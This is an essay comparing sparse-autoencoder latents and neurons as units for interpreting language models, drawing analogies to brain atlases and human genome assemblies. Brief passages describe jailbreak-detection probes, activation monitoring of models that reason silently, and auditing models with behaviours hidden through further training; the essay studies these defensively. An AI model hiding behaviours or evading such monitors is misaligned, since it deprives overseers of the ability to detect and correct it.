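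These numbers would be compatible if the finer maps simply subdivided the coarser ones. In 2009 Jason Bohland and colleagues compared eight modern parcellations to see how well their regions correspond. For a region $A$ in one atlas and a region $B$ in another, they calculated the share of $A$ that lies inside $B$:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}.$$

If $A$ has a volume of 100 and sits entirely inside $B$, which has a volume of 400, then $P(B \mid A) = 1$ and $P(A \mid B) = 0.25$. This is the pattern expected when $A$ is a subdivision of $B$. Overall, though, the atlases agreed poorly, and some pairs agreed no better than chance.

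How much the choice of parcellation matters depends on the question. In 2010 Andrew Zalesky and colleagues built networks of the brain's wiring from different parcellations and measured their "small-worldness", which is high when a network has tight local clusters but short routes between distant parts. It was 1.9 with a standard atlas of about 100 regions and 53.6 with 4,000 random regions. But the brain qualified as a small-world network at every scale, and parcellations with the same number of regions gave similar values. Borders matter more for finding out *which* regions are connected. When Stephen Smith and colleagues simulated brain scans in 2011, they recovered the connections much less accurately if regions mixed signals from functionally different areas.

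Matthew Glasser and colleagues probably made the best attempt at finding natural borders, in 2016. They combined several kinds of scan, including measures of cortical thickness, task activity and connectivity, and looked for places where more than one of them changed. They mapped 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of them new. Their software then detected 96.6% of the areas in people whose scans it had not been trained on, which is good evidence that many of the areas are more than a drawing convention. This didn't settle how to divide the cortex, though. Two years later Salim Arslan and colleagues compared dozens of parcellation methods and found that none was best at everything.

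A familiar label can stay in use without the evidence that originally supported it. Many imaging studies took their Brodmann numbers from the Talairach atlas. Talairach and Tournoux had estimated where the areas were by comparing the brain in their atlas with Brodmann's drawings, without examining any cells. In 1999, Katrin Amunts and colleagues examined the cells of ten brains and found that the volume of area 44, part of a region involved in speech, differed between people by up to a factor of ten.

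### Gene catalogues and the changing gene

Geneticists have redefined their main unit, the gene, several times without discarding their catalogues. Wilhelm Johannsen, who coined the word "gene" in 1909, used it for whatever causes an inherited difference and avoided guessing what it was made of. In the 1940s, geneticists came to define a gene as the thing that makes one enzyme. In 1977 researchers discovered that many genes lie in separate pieces along the DNA. Cells can join these pieces in different ways, so one gene can make several proteins. In 2007 Mark Gerstein and colleagues proposed defining a gene as a union of sequences that encode a coherent set of products, and those products may overlap.

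Victor McKusick first published his catalogue of inherited human traits and disorders in 1966, and its online successor is still in use. Its entries stayed useful as the definition of a gene changed because they recorded families, symptoms and, later, positions in the DNA, which people could reinterpret under a new definition. A list of gene names alone would have been much less useful.

### The case for latents

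If the superposition hypothesis is right, latents are the natural units of a language model and neurons are more or less arbitrary mixtures of them. In 2023 the evidence against neurons looked strong. Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that when Anthropic researchers graded the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0. In his own project at OpenAI, which used GPT-4 to explain neurons, about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the most generous measure. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites several automated tests in which the latents of learned dictionaries were easier to interpret than neurons.

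Latents can also describe parts of a model that have no neurons, since neurons exist only inside the MLPs, whereas an SAE can decompose the residual stream or the output of attention. They can be much more specific than neurons, because one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and a dictionary for it can have a million latents. Some latents clearly affect the model's behavior. When Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models in 2024, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation.

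However, a latent can have a striking effect without being a natural unit. If latents were natural units, we would expect two training runs on the same data to find roughly the same ones, and larger dictionaries to add new latents without changing the old ones.

### Different seeds and different sizes

In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents appeared in both runs. They found similar disagreement in other models and with several SAE designs, although an older design with a different sparsity penalty was more consistent across seeds.

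Shabalin and Piotrowski did the same with transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted two latents as the same if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, where

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions usually score within a few hundredths of zero, so a match at 0.7 is almost certainly not an accident. It is still fairly lenient, because the two directions can be 45 degrees apart. The last two columns below follow from their counts.

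| Latents per dictionary | Latents with a match in the other run | Share of the dictionary | Share of the matched latents that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of latents that both runs found. In the largest dictionary, these shared latents accounted for 14% of all activations, so most of what a user would see there depends on the seed.

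The low overlap between runs is hard to explain as random selection from a set of real concepts too large for any dictionary to hold. If each run picked concepts at random, larger dictionaries would overlap more, but the overlap fell from 30% to 2% as the dictionaries grew. A 2% overlap between two dictionaries of a million would also imply about 45 million concepts in this one layer. The data could fit better if every run found the same common concepts plus some of a huge number of rare ones, but users would still get an arbitrary sample of the rare ones.

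Dictionary size causes a separate problem. Suppose a model represents text in 3 languages on 4 topics. A dictionary with 7 latents can have one for each language and one for each topic, so every passage activates two latents, such as "French" and "law". A dictionary with 12 latents can have one for each combination, so a passage activates only one, such as "French law". Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the training objective adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, which makes the loss $2\lambda$ for the first dictionary and $\lambda$ for the second. Training therefore favors the combinations when the dictionary is large enough, even though the model may handle language and topic separately.

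Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that real dictionaries do something like this. When they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, which meant the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Others could only replace latents that were already there. They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents and found that many of these latents were combinations. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. The method doesn't determine which dictionary has the right level of detail, and they suggest choosing whichever size suits the task.

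### What happened when Google DeepMind used latents

Units can be useful without being natural, so the most damaging result for SAEs may have been a practical one. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training examples. An ordinary linear classifier on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single latent did poorly. One using around 20 latents fit the training examples but did distinctly worse than the ordinary classifier on unfamiliar prompts. If one or a few latents had captured harmful intent, classifiers using them should have worked especially well on new prompts.

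This was only one kind of task, and it favours classifiers, which need labelled examples of something the researcher already knows to look for. The team still thought SAEs could be useful for exploring a model without a hypothesis, but it made SAE research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 1, 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues described a wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by results.

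Eighteen days later Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the much larger second suite. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy helped write both documents. A team can, without contradiction, doubt that latents are the right units and still expect other people to find good uses for them, particularly after seeing the research that followed its first release. But a newcomer who sees a suite with over a trillion trained parameters could easily overestimate the team's confidence in those units.

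Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. One reason, according to Lindsey, is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations. A monitor has to detect particular kinds of misbehaviour, which doesn't require a complete list of the model's parts.

### Latents compared with plain neurons

For several years most researchers compared SAEs with other SAEs. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared them with the model's own neurons. They ran a standard set of SAE benchmarks on five language models, and latents and neurons scored in a similar range on all eight measures. On sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a concept from a few units, the scores in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were 0.846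 for an SAE, 0.854 for a transcoder and 0.827 for neurons.

The neurons of a model with random, untrained weights scored 0.798 on the same test. Since an untrained model gets almost the same score, the benchmark is a poor guide to which units are natural, and the result is better evidence against the benchmark than for neurons. When only the ten most active neurons were kept for each token, they accounted for 16% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE.

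To follow the later experiments, it helps to know that even a neuron takes some defining. In most current models, an MLP neuron computes two numbers from its input, a gate $g$ and a value $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If $g = 4$ and $u = 3$, the activation $a$ is about 11.8. If $u$ is $-3$, it is about $-11.8$. If $g$ is $-4$ and $u$ is 3, it is only about $-0.2$. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it has two strong states that push the model in opposite directions. Different inputs cause these states, and recent studies count them as separate units, called *poles*. The 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B then become 20,480 units, close to the number of latents that both of the million-latent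 transcoders found.

Shabalin and Piotrowski think this is no coincidence. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they looked for latents whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron's. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these neuron copies make up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of the activations for the 1B model, and 37.1% of the dictionary but 82.8% of the activations for the 27B model. They are rare in early layers. Ye and colleagues found that most transcoder latents have no matching neuron, which is consistent with these results because the latents without a match activate much less often.

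The remaining latents seem to be less faithful to the model. One test uses the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output of a layer changes when each input changes slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder's Jacobian scored about 0.3 against the real MLP's. The neuron copies alone scored equally well, and all the other latents together scored about 0.05. With one training method, the other latents also stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. In a single run with the JumpReLU method, which Gemma Scope uses, most of the active latents moved away, so this particular finding may not apply to Google's dictionaries.

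The training objective only loosely determines the units. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the latents at the directions of neurons, 92% of them ended up at least roughly aligned with a neuron, compared with 11% when the latents started at random directions. Both dictionaries reached the same loss, so how well they reconstruct the model gives no reason to prefer either, although they contain very different units.

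The two kinds of unit sometimes lead to the same discovery, as we would expect of a natural unit. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Copies of these neurons appeared in three public transcoders, and removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLPs with only their most active neurons. These neurons alone did worse than transcoders. With one trained linear map to correct their output, they preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. This suggests that part of what a transcoder learns doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison slightly favoured the neurons, though, because the map was trained directly to preserve predictions, while standard transcoders are trained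 only to reconstruct the MLP's output.

### The return to neurons in autumn 2026

By October 2026, therefore, there was a respectable case that neurons were underrated. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in his essay, arguing that the field misread its original evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce.

That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car detector that seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons, as if to store it for later neurons to recover. According to the essay, no later neuron recovers it, and nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. The famous cat-and-car neuron also came from this model, and Cammarata now believes it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

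The most convincing part is an experiment in which Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. He then varied the size of the model by a factor of 300. The neurons of the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a network with fewer neurons will pack more unrelated concepts into each.

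The essay offers only a preliminary audit of language models. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says the exact figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing. This is a problem because his main explanation for odd neurons is that they come to detect related things over time. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself". The person grading it partly decides whether that is one concept or three.

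The essay drew both enthusiasm and doubts. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, collects some of the doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but saw no reason to change the big picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His objection would stand even if every neuron had one clear job, because describing each neuron isn't enough to explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer.

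#### Goodfire's measurements

In November Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its experts to zero, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single causal role or one that mattered far more than the others.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron studied. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire on a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is easier than the task a safety researcher would usually have. Suppose that a neuron fires on 1 passage in 1,000, and that the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag about 1 and wrongly flag about 50, so only about 2% of its flags would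 be correct. A harder test removed the neuron and replaced it with activations simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous outside study of 23 open models, tested the sparsity result by measuring how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which seems to support Goodfire, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The number matters more than the share to anyone who hopes to read an explanation of how a model chose a word.

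inneratom-ai also found that in Goodfire's model the share was about 18% instead of 7.8% after counting a shared expert that Goodfire had left untouched. Ranking all the active neurons together brought the requirement down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method had almost the same effect. Nobody has yet run this check on the Qwen model.

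#### Looking at what a neuron writes

Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program study neurons by their outputs. One of them, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". The two inputs seem unrelated without that output, and an existing automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

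Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but these neurons tended to represent concepts related to the fact.

Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's latents had a similar result, so changing the unit has not removed the trained classifier's advantage. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a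 model through further training.

### What learned dictionaries still offer

These results are mostly about MLPs, but a model's parts communicate through the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition happens in the stream but not in MLP neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, each side has been correct about a different part of the model. Gemma Scope 2 would then need learned directions for the residual stream but could use neurons for much of the MLPs.

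Dictionaries also pick up detail that neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the best transcoder latent activated most strongly on the phrase itself, while for neurons the figure was close to zero. Sparse probing had given the neurons a nearly perfect score on the same phrases, which is another reason to distrust that method. In Gemma 3 4B, they found three neurons that were active for the colour red but also had other meanings, and transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons to represent red much more cleanly. Neurons were as easy to interpret as latents at their strongest activations, but clearly harder over their full range.

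Explanations built from neurons can also be very long. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons per token across its 62 layers, or about 4,600 per layer, whereas Google's dictionaries aim for at most 150 active latents. The comparison is unequal because those dictionaries don't have to keep the rise in loss below 2.9% when they replace every layer at once. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski limited circuits to between 10 and 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders captured more of the computation than neurons did. This qualifies the earlier finding by Arora and colleagues that neuron circuits are just as sparse and faithful.

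Perhaps the best defence of latents is to claim only that they are useful, not that they are natural. Paulo and Belrose themselves describe an SAE's latents as a useful decomposition instead of a list of what the model really uses. Researchers can design such a tool around their question. For example, in Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der and two colleagues call SAEs a valuable tool and present a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. On this view, two seeds can give different latents without that being a problem, just as police districts can differ from school districts. But "latent 500" then names a part of somebody's tool, so researchers can't treat a catalogue of such latents as a list of the model's parts.

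### What to release when the units may change

A laboratory that publishes an atlas now can't know which units people will prefer in five years, but it can favour material that people could divide up again. BigBrain is a good example from neuroscience. Amunts and colleagues cut one brain into 7,404 thin slices and published the reconstructed images in 2013. In 2020 Konrad Wagstyl and colleagues used those images to trace the six layers of the cortex across the whole brain, a division the original release did not contain.

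The weights of a model are the closest equivalent, since neurons, latents and any units adopted later all derive from them. Stored activations also remain usable when the units change, but they are very large. One activation of Gemma 2 9B takes up 14,336 bytes at one site in one layer, while the token it belongs to fits in 4. A laboratory could therefore publish the exact text and the code, which take up thousands of times less space, and let others recompute the activations they need. This only works if the laboratory can share the text. Alibaba trained its dictionaries on in-house data, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly or change one training choice to measure its effect.

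Training the same dictionary with a second seed takes as much compute as training the first, but a laboratory wouldn't have to do it for every layer and setting. Google already provides extra seeds for one setting at its four favoured layers. It could use them to score each latent by how closely it matches one in another run, and a site like Neuronpedia could display the score next to the label. Users would then know which latents might be accidents of training. The score is more useful for ruling latents out than for proving that they are real, because two runs with the same objective can produce the same error.

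Labels are the most fragile part of a release, and labels of SAE latents are more fragile than labels of neurons. Retraining an SAE makes all its old labels useless. A neuron keeps its layer and number for as long as people use the model, and usually through further training too, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron of a modified model with the same neuron in the original. A neuron's label can still be wrong or incomplete, as the one for the "John" neuron was.

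Laboratories should release labels anyway, because newcomers rely on them and they cost little compared with training. To make labels last, laboratories could follow McKusick's catalogue and store each one with its evidence, including the passages that activate the unit, what the unit writes to the residual stream, and which model wrote the description. Where two sets of units exist for the same layer, the laboratory could also publish how they overlap, using the formula that Bohland and colleagues applied to brain regions. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical latent that copies a neuron fires about a third as often as the neuron. If a neuron fires on 300 tokens and the latent fires on 100 of those, then $P(\text{neuron} \mid \text{latent})$ is 1 and $P(\text{latent} \mid \text{neuron})$ is about 0.33. Someone who switched from latents to neurons could then keep the latent's label as a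 description of part of what the neuron does.

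## Standards: shared coordinates, defaults and new versions

If the whole field used the same units, nobody would need to translate labels between latents and neurons. A standard is an agreed choice that becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Atlases depend on several standards. A *coordinate system* gives each position a name that others can look up. A *default version* is the one people use unless they have a reason to choose another. A *test of quality* is a shared way to measure whether one version is better than another.

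Standards don't all benefit equally from being popular. It matters more that everyone uses the same coordinate system than which one they use, but a bad test misleads more people as it becomes more popular.

### One variant, two positions

A genome assembly serves as a coordinate system by numbering the letters along each chromosome. A full address gives the chromosome, the number and the assembly version, because corrections change the numbering. If a new version adds 1,000 letters to fill a gap, every later position on that chromosome goes up by 1,000. Many such changes separate GRCh37 (2009) from GRCh38 (2013).

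Factor V Leiden, a variant that makes blood clot too easily, has different positions in two versions of the human reference genome. *NM_000130.4(F5):c.1601G>A (p.Arg534Gln)*, an entry in ClinVar, the US government's database of medically relevant variants, puts it at position 169,519,049 of chromosome 1 in GRCh37 and 169,549,811 in GRCh38. The newer version has 30,762 more letters before that point. The letter at the site also changed, according to *Laboratory considerations for GRCh37 to GRCh38 reference genome transition* (Aggarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2025), which gives guidance for American laboratories. GRCh37 happened to contain the Leiden letter, T, while GRCh38 has the usual C.

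| | GRCh37 | GRCh38 |
|---|---|---|
| Position on chromosome 1 | 169,519,049 | 169,549,811 |
| Letter in the reference | T (Leiden) | C (usual) |
| Result for someone with no Leiden copies | Differs on both copies | No difference |
| Result for someone with two Leiden copies | No difference | Differs on both copies |

Software that lists only differences from GRCh37 would therefore report nothing at this site for the patients at greatest risk. Converting the position without checking the letter would not fix this. Even specialists can easily make mistakes. Park, Yoon and Park (2023) discuss this variant in *Evaluation of Liftover Tools* and print its two positions the wrong way round.

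Programs called liftover tools do the conversion. They use a file that lists which stretches of the two assemblies match and how far each has moved, so converting a position usually means finding its stretch and adding that distance. Park and colleagues tested three tools on about 1.57 million ClinVar variants and found them between 99.69% and 99.99% accurate. The best tool missed 198 variants and the worst missed 4,795.

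Among the variants with well-reviewed classifications, the tool CrossMap failed on 68 that cause disease or probably do, and 57 of these were in one gene, *HNF1B*. Variants in this gene can cause inherited kidney disease, so a laboratory that tests patients for that disease would find CrossMap much less reliable than its 99.81% average suggests.

Even a perfect conversion is not as good as a new analysis of the raw data. If software misplaced a fragment because GRCh37 had a gap, liftover only converts the error into new coordinates. *The International Genome Sample Resource (IGSR) collection*, which describes the data of a large public sequencing project, makes this point to explain why the project's samples needed a fresh analysis on GRCh38.

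### Why laboratories stayed with GRCh37

Six or seven years after GRCh38 came out, Lansdon and colleagues surveyed 28 clinical laboratories. Only two had switched to it completely, and 15 had no plans to. Of the 26 that hadn't fully switched, 14 said the benefit did not justify the time and money, and 12 said they lacked the staff. Switching requires a laboratory to revalidate its whole analysis and realign its stored patient data, as one of the researchers explained to his hospital, Children's Mercy.

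Lansdon and colleagues expected this to change within one or two years because the big databases had moved, but it changed more slowly. *A Framework for Bioinformatic Reporting in Prenatal Sequencing*, a review from January 2026, found that 120 of 154 studies had used GRCh37 and only eight had used GRCh38. The other 26 didn't say which version they used, which makes any position they report ambiguous. Some of the studies are old, so these counts don't measure current practice.

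GRCh37 was already good for most purposes. *Evaluation of GRCh38 and de novo haploid genome assemblies* reports that GRCh37 could place 99.92% of the fragments in one person's data. GRCh38 placed about 64% of the remainder, or roughly 5 extra fragments in every 10,000. The new version also introduced some errors, including false duplicates of three medically relevant genes, which Aggarwal and colleagues advise laboratories to hide.

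Laboratories also depended on other people's data. To find the cause of a rare disease, they discard variants that are common in healthy people, and they get variant frequencies mainly from a database called gnomAD. It offered no data aligned to GRCh38 until late 2019, six years after the assembly came out. A laboratory that switched before then had a better reference genome but was less able to interpret the variants it found. *GREGoR*, an overview from a US rare-disease consortium, attributes part of GRCh37's "entrenchment" to such delays in databases and tools.

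Support for the old version then gave users one less reason to switch. In 2020 the US National Center for Biotechnology Information updated its list of genes for GRCh37 because many users had asked for it (NCBI, 2020).

Staying on an older assembly can leave patients without a clear diagnosis. *Re-Analysis on GRCh38 with the MANE Select Transcript* describes people with primary ciliary dyskinesia, an inherited lung disease, whose diagnosis became clear only after a new analysis. That analysis changed both the assembly and the standard description of the gene, so the move to GRCh38 may be only part of the reason. *GREGoR* reports that the choice of assembly affects about 1% of the protein-coding part of the genome, including eight known disease genes.

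### The gap-free genome and the missing GRCh39

The first gap-free assembly, T2T-CHM13, came out in 2022. According to *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics*, it supplied the missing 8% of the genome and added almost 200 million letters compared with GRCh38. It also contained 1,956 new predicted genes, 140 of which resemble known protein-coding genes. In tests, it improved the detection of variants in 622 medically relevant genes.

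Few rare-disease researchers have adopted T2T-CHM13, however. The review lists five studies that used it. None produced a new diagnosis, although most set out to examine variants that doctors had already found. Users also have sequences from far fewer people to compare with a patient's. Researchers had realigned 3,202 genomes to T2T-CHM13, while gnomAD has sequences from 807,162 people. Several widely used programs don't support T2T-CHM13.

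The Genome Reference Consortium, which maintains the assembly, has indefinitely postponed the next official version, GRCh39, while it evaluates the gap-free genome and the pangenome. Meanwhile, it is issuing patches, which supply corrected sequences alongside the chromosomes and leave every existing position unchanged. By May 2022 there were 164 such corrections, and 90 patches with alternative versions of variable regions.

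Patches spare users from conversion, but help only those who load them. The review lists seven combinations of sequences that researchers call GRCh38, and warns that this makes results harder to reproduce. Keeping the same name can therefore hide differences that a new version number would have made obvious.

GRCh38 also remains useful to people who prefer the pangenome. Their software can match fragments to the pangenome and then project the result onto GRCh38 so that older programs can read it. NHGRI's *HGRP Planning Meeting Report* (2023) recommended assessing what it would take to stop using GRCh38 in this way. Aggarwal and colleagues expect some laboratories to have to support both GRCh37 and GRCh38, possibly forever, because old reports and tests of relatives refer to GRCh37.

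### Brain coordinates that needed undoing

Neuroscientists had a harder conversion problem. Talairach and MNI coordinates look the same because both give a position as three distances in millimetres from a point deep in the brain. But the MNI template is larger than the brain that Talairach and Tournoux used and has a different shape, so the same three numbers refer to different places.

Matthew Brett wrote a popular conversion formula around 1999, and Jack Lancaster and colleagues published a more accurate one in 2007. Their results can differ enough to put a finding in a different region. For example, Brett's formula converts the MNI point (40, −60, 50) to about (40, −56, 49), while Lancaster's version for SPM, a common analysis program, converts it to about (35, −62, 44), which is 9 millimetres away.

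Researchers who combine old studies therefore have to know which formula each one used. *Structural brain changes in first episode Schizophrenia compared with Fronto-Temporal Lobar Degeneration* undid Brett's conversion on some published coordinates and then applied Lancaster's. *Toward literature-based feature selection for diagnostic classification*, which combined studies of depression, used Lancaster's formula for every study that needed conversion except one, whose coordinates had already been converted with Brett's. If a paper doesn't mention its formula, nobody can reliably undo the conversion.

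Researchers still have to convert between coordinate systems, even though MNI coordinates have largely become the standard. *Revised cytoarchitectonic mapping of the human premotor cortex identifies seven areas*, a 2025 study, had to convert Talairach coordinates from older papers. It converted them to an MNI space based on one man's brain and compared them with maps in another MNI space, based on an average of many brains. The name "MNI", like "GRCh38", covers several related references.

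The Allen Institute avoided much of this trouble for mice. Its Common Coordinate Framework, which Quanxin Wang and colleagues described in 2020, is an average of 1,675 mouse brains. Researchers can use it to place gene activity, nerve connections and electrode recordings in the same three-dimensional space. The institute also produced many of the datasets that people wanted to combine, so the framework was useful before other laboratories had adopted it.

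This was easier in mice because the animals were young adults of a single inbred strain, whose brains vary much less than human ones. Many laboratories still used the names and borders from an older atlas by Keith Franklin and George Paxinos. In 2019 Uree Chon and colleagues redrew those labels in the Allen coordinate space, so people could share coordinates without agreeing on where the regions lie.

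### Can a field get stuck with a bad standard?

Economists call it lock-in when a group stays with a standard although everyone would be better off with another. The argument goes as follows:

1. A standard is more useful to each person if more people use it.
2. Each person pays their own cost of switching.
3. The first people to switch therefore pay the cost before they get most of the benefit.
4. So everyone may wait for the others, even if they would all gain by switching together.

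Suppose a standard is worth its quality plus 10 times the share of the field that uses it. The old standard has a quality of 5, the new one has a quality of 10, and switching costs 3. If everyone uses the old one, each person gets $5 + 10 = 15$. Someone who switches alone gets $10 - 3 = 7$, but if everyone switches, each gets $10 + 10 - 3 = 17$. In general, if a share $p$ of the field has already switched, the next person gains by switching if

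$$10 + 10p - 3 > 5 + 10(1 - p),$$

which is true if $p$ is above 0.4. Persuading 40% of the field to move is enough to bring the rest along, so moving one big database may do more than urging hundreds of laboratories to switch.

The first premise fits the history of GRCh37 well, since laboratories needed gnomAD. But their slowness to switch doesn't prove lock-in. If the extra 5 fragments in 10,000 were worth less to a typical laboratory than the cost of switching, staying would have made sense even if every other laboratory had moved. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because "the benefit doesn't justify the cost" fits both. A missed diagnosis also harms patients, so a decision that is sensible for the laboratory can still be bad overall.

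People can also worry too much about lock-in, because a poor standard that everyone shares may be better than several good ones. If the field in the example splits evenly between two new standards of quality 9, each person gets $9 + 5 = 14$, less than the 15 they all had with the old standard, even if switching takes no effort.

This reply assumes that people can't use work done in the other standard. If conversion recovers a share $k$ of that work's value, each person gets $9 + 5 + 5k$, which exceeds 15 when $k$ is above 0.2. The case for a single standard is therefore stronger when conversion works poorly. Geneticists managed with two assemblies for more than a decade because liftover works for nearly all small variants, but dictionaries for language models are much harder to convert.

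### Addresses and defaults for latents

A latent's address on Neuronpedia consists of the model, the dictionary and a number. For example, *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k* is the page for a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on the residual stream at layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B. The short name omits the dictionary's sparsity (an average of 41 latents active at a time), but the page gives the exact file.

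Latent 501 is generally unrelated to latent 500, so there are no matching stretches of latents that a liftover tool could convert by adding an offset to their numbers.

Choosing a dictionary is another problem. One version of Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the files for the smallest Gemma 2 model, has five dictionaries of 65,000 latents for layer 6, which average 17, 30, 56, 107 and 208 active latents. A sixth folder, called "canonical", saves users from choosing. Google deleted the canonical folders from the main version within months of the release, but the name remained in SAELens, the free library that most people use to load the files. Google's ready-made code for the model loads a canonical dictionary.

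"Canonical" can only mean conventional here, since the field has no agreed measure of which dictionary is best. A default is still valuable, because researchers can compare individual latents across papers that use the same dictionary. But if a paper specifies only "the canonical SAE", readers must rely on a library's record of which file that was. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) does better by giving the file paths, including layer, width and sparsity, and the versions of SAELens it used.

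That paper, from October 2026, still ran its experiments on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had used the same layer for its main tests of sparsity and dictionary size. The stated reason was that it was one of the two layers with the most dictionaries. Gemma Scope has seven dictionary sizes for that layer and only two for most other layers of the model. This is a good reason to choose the layer for a study that compares dictionaries, but a weaker one for a study of how language models think.

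Example code can set a default by accident. On its page for the 4B chat version of Gemma 3, Google recommends dictionaries with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and medium sparsity, but the example code there loads one with 16,000 latents and the lowest number of active ones. The code also asks for layer 12, which isn't among the four layers in the folder it loads from, so someone seems to have copied it from the page for another model. Anyone who runs the code will notice the missing layer, but a beginner who fixes the layer number could easily keep the other settings.

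### File formats and shared tests

SAELens gives dictionaries from different makers a common format. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a release by outside researchers, covers Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, and users can load all of it with SAELens. The same format has therefore worked across a change of model, which no latent number has done. The format does change, and version 6 of SAELens came with a migration guide, according to Neuronpedia, a project of the same organization.

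A shared format also needs shared conventions about the activations that go in. Lieberum and colleagues divided activations by a constant $C$ during training, because activation sizes vary greatly between layers. If users forgot to do the same, the wrong latents would fire. Before releasing the dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues multiplied the thresholds by $C$ and adjusted the biases to match, so that users can put in raw activations. With $C = 50$, for example, a threshold of 0.1 becomes 5. Layer numbers need a convention too. McDougall and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth. Genetics has the same problem, because some common file formats count DNA letters from 0 and others from 1.

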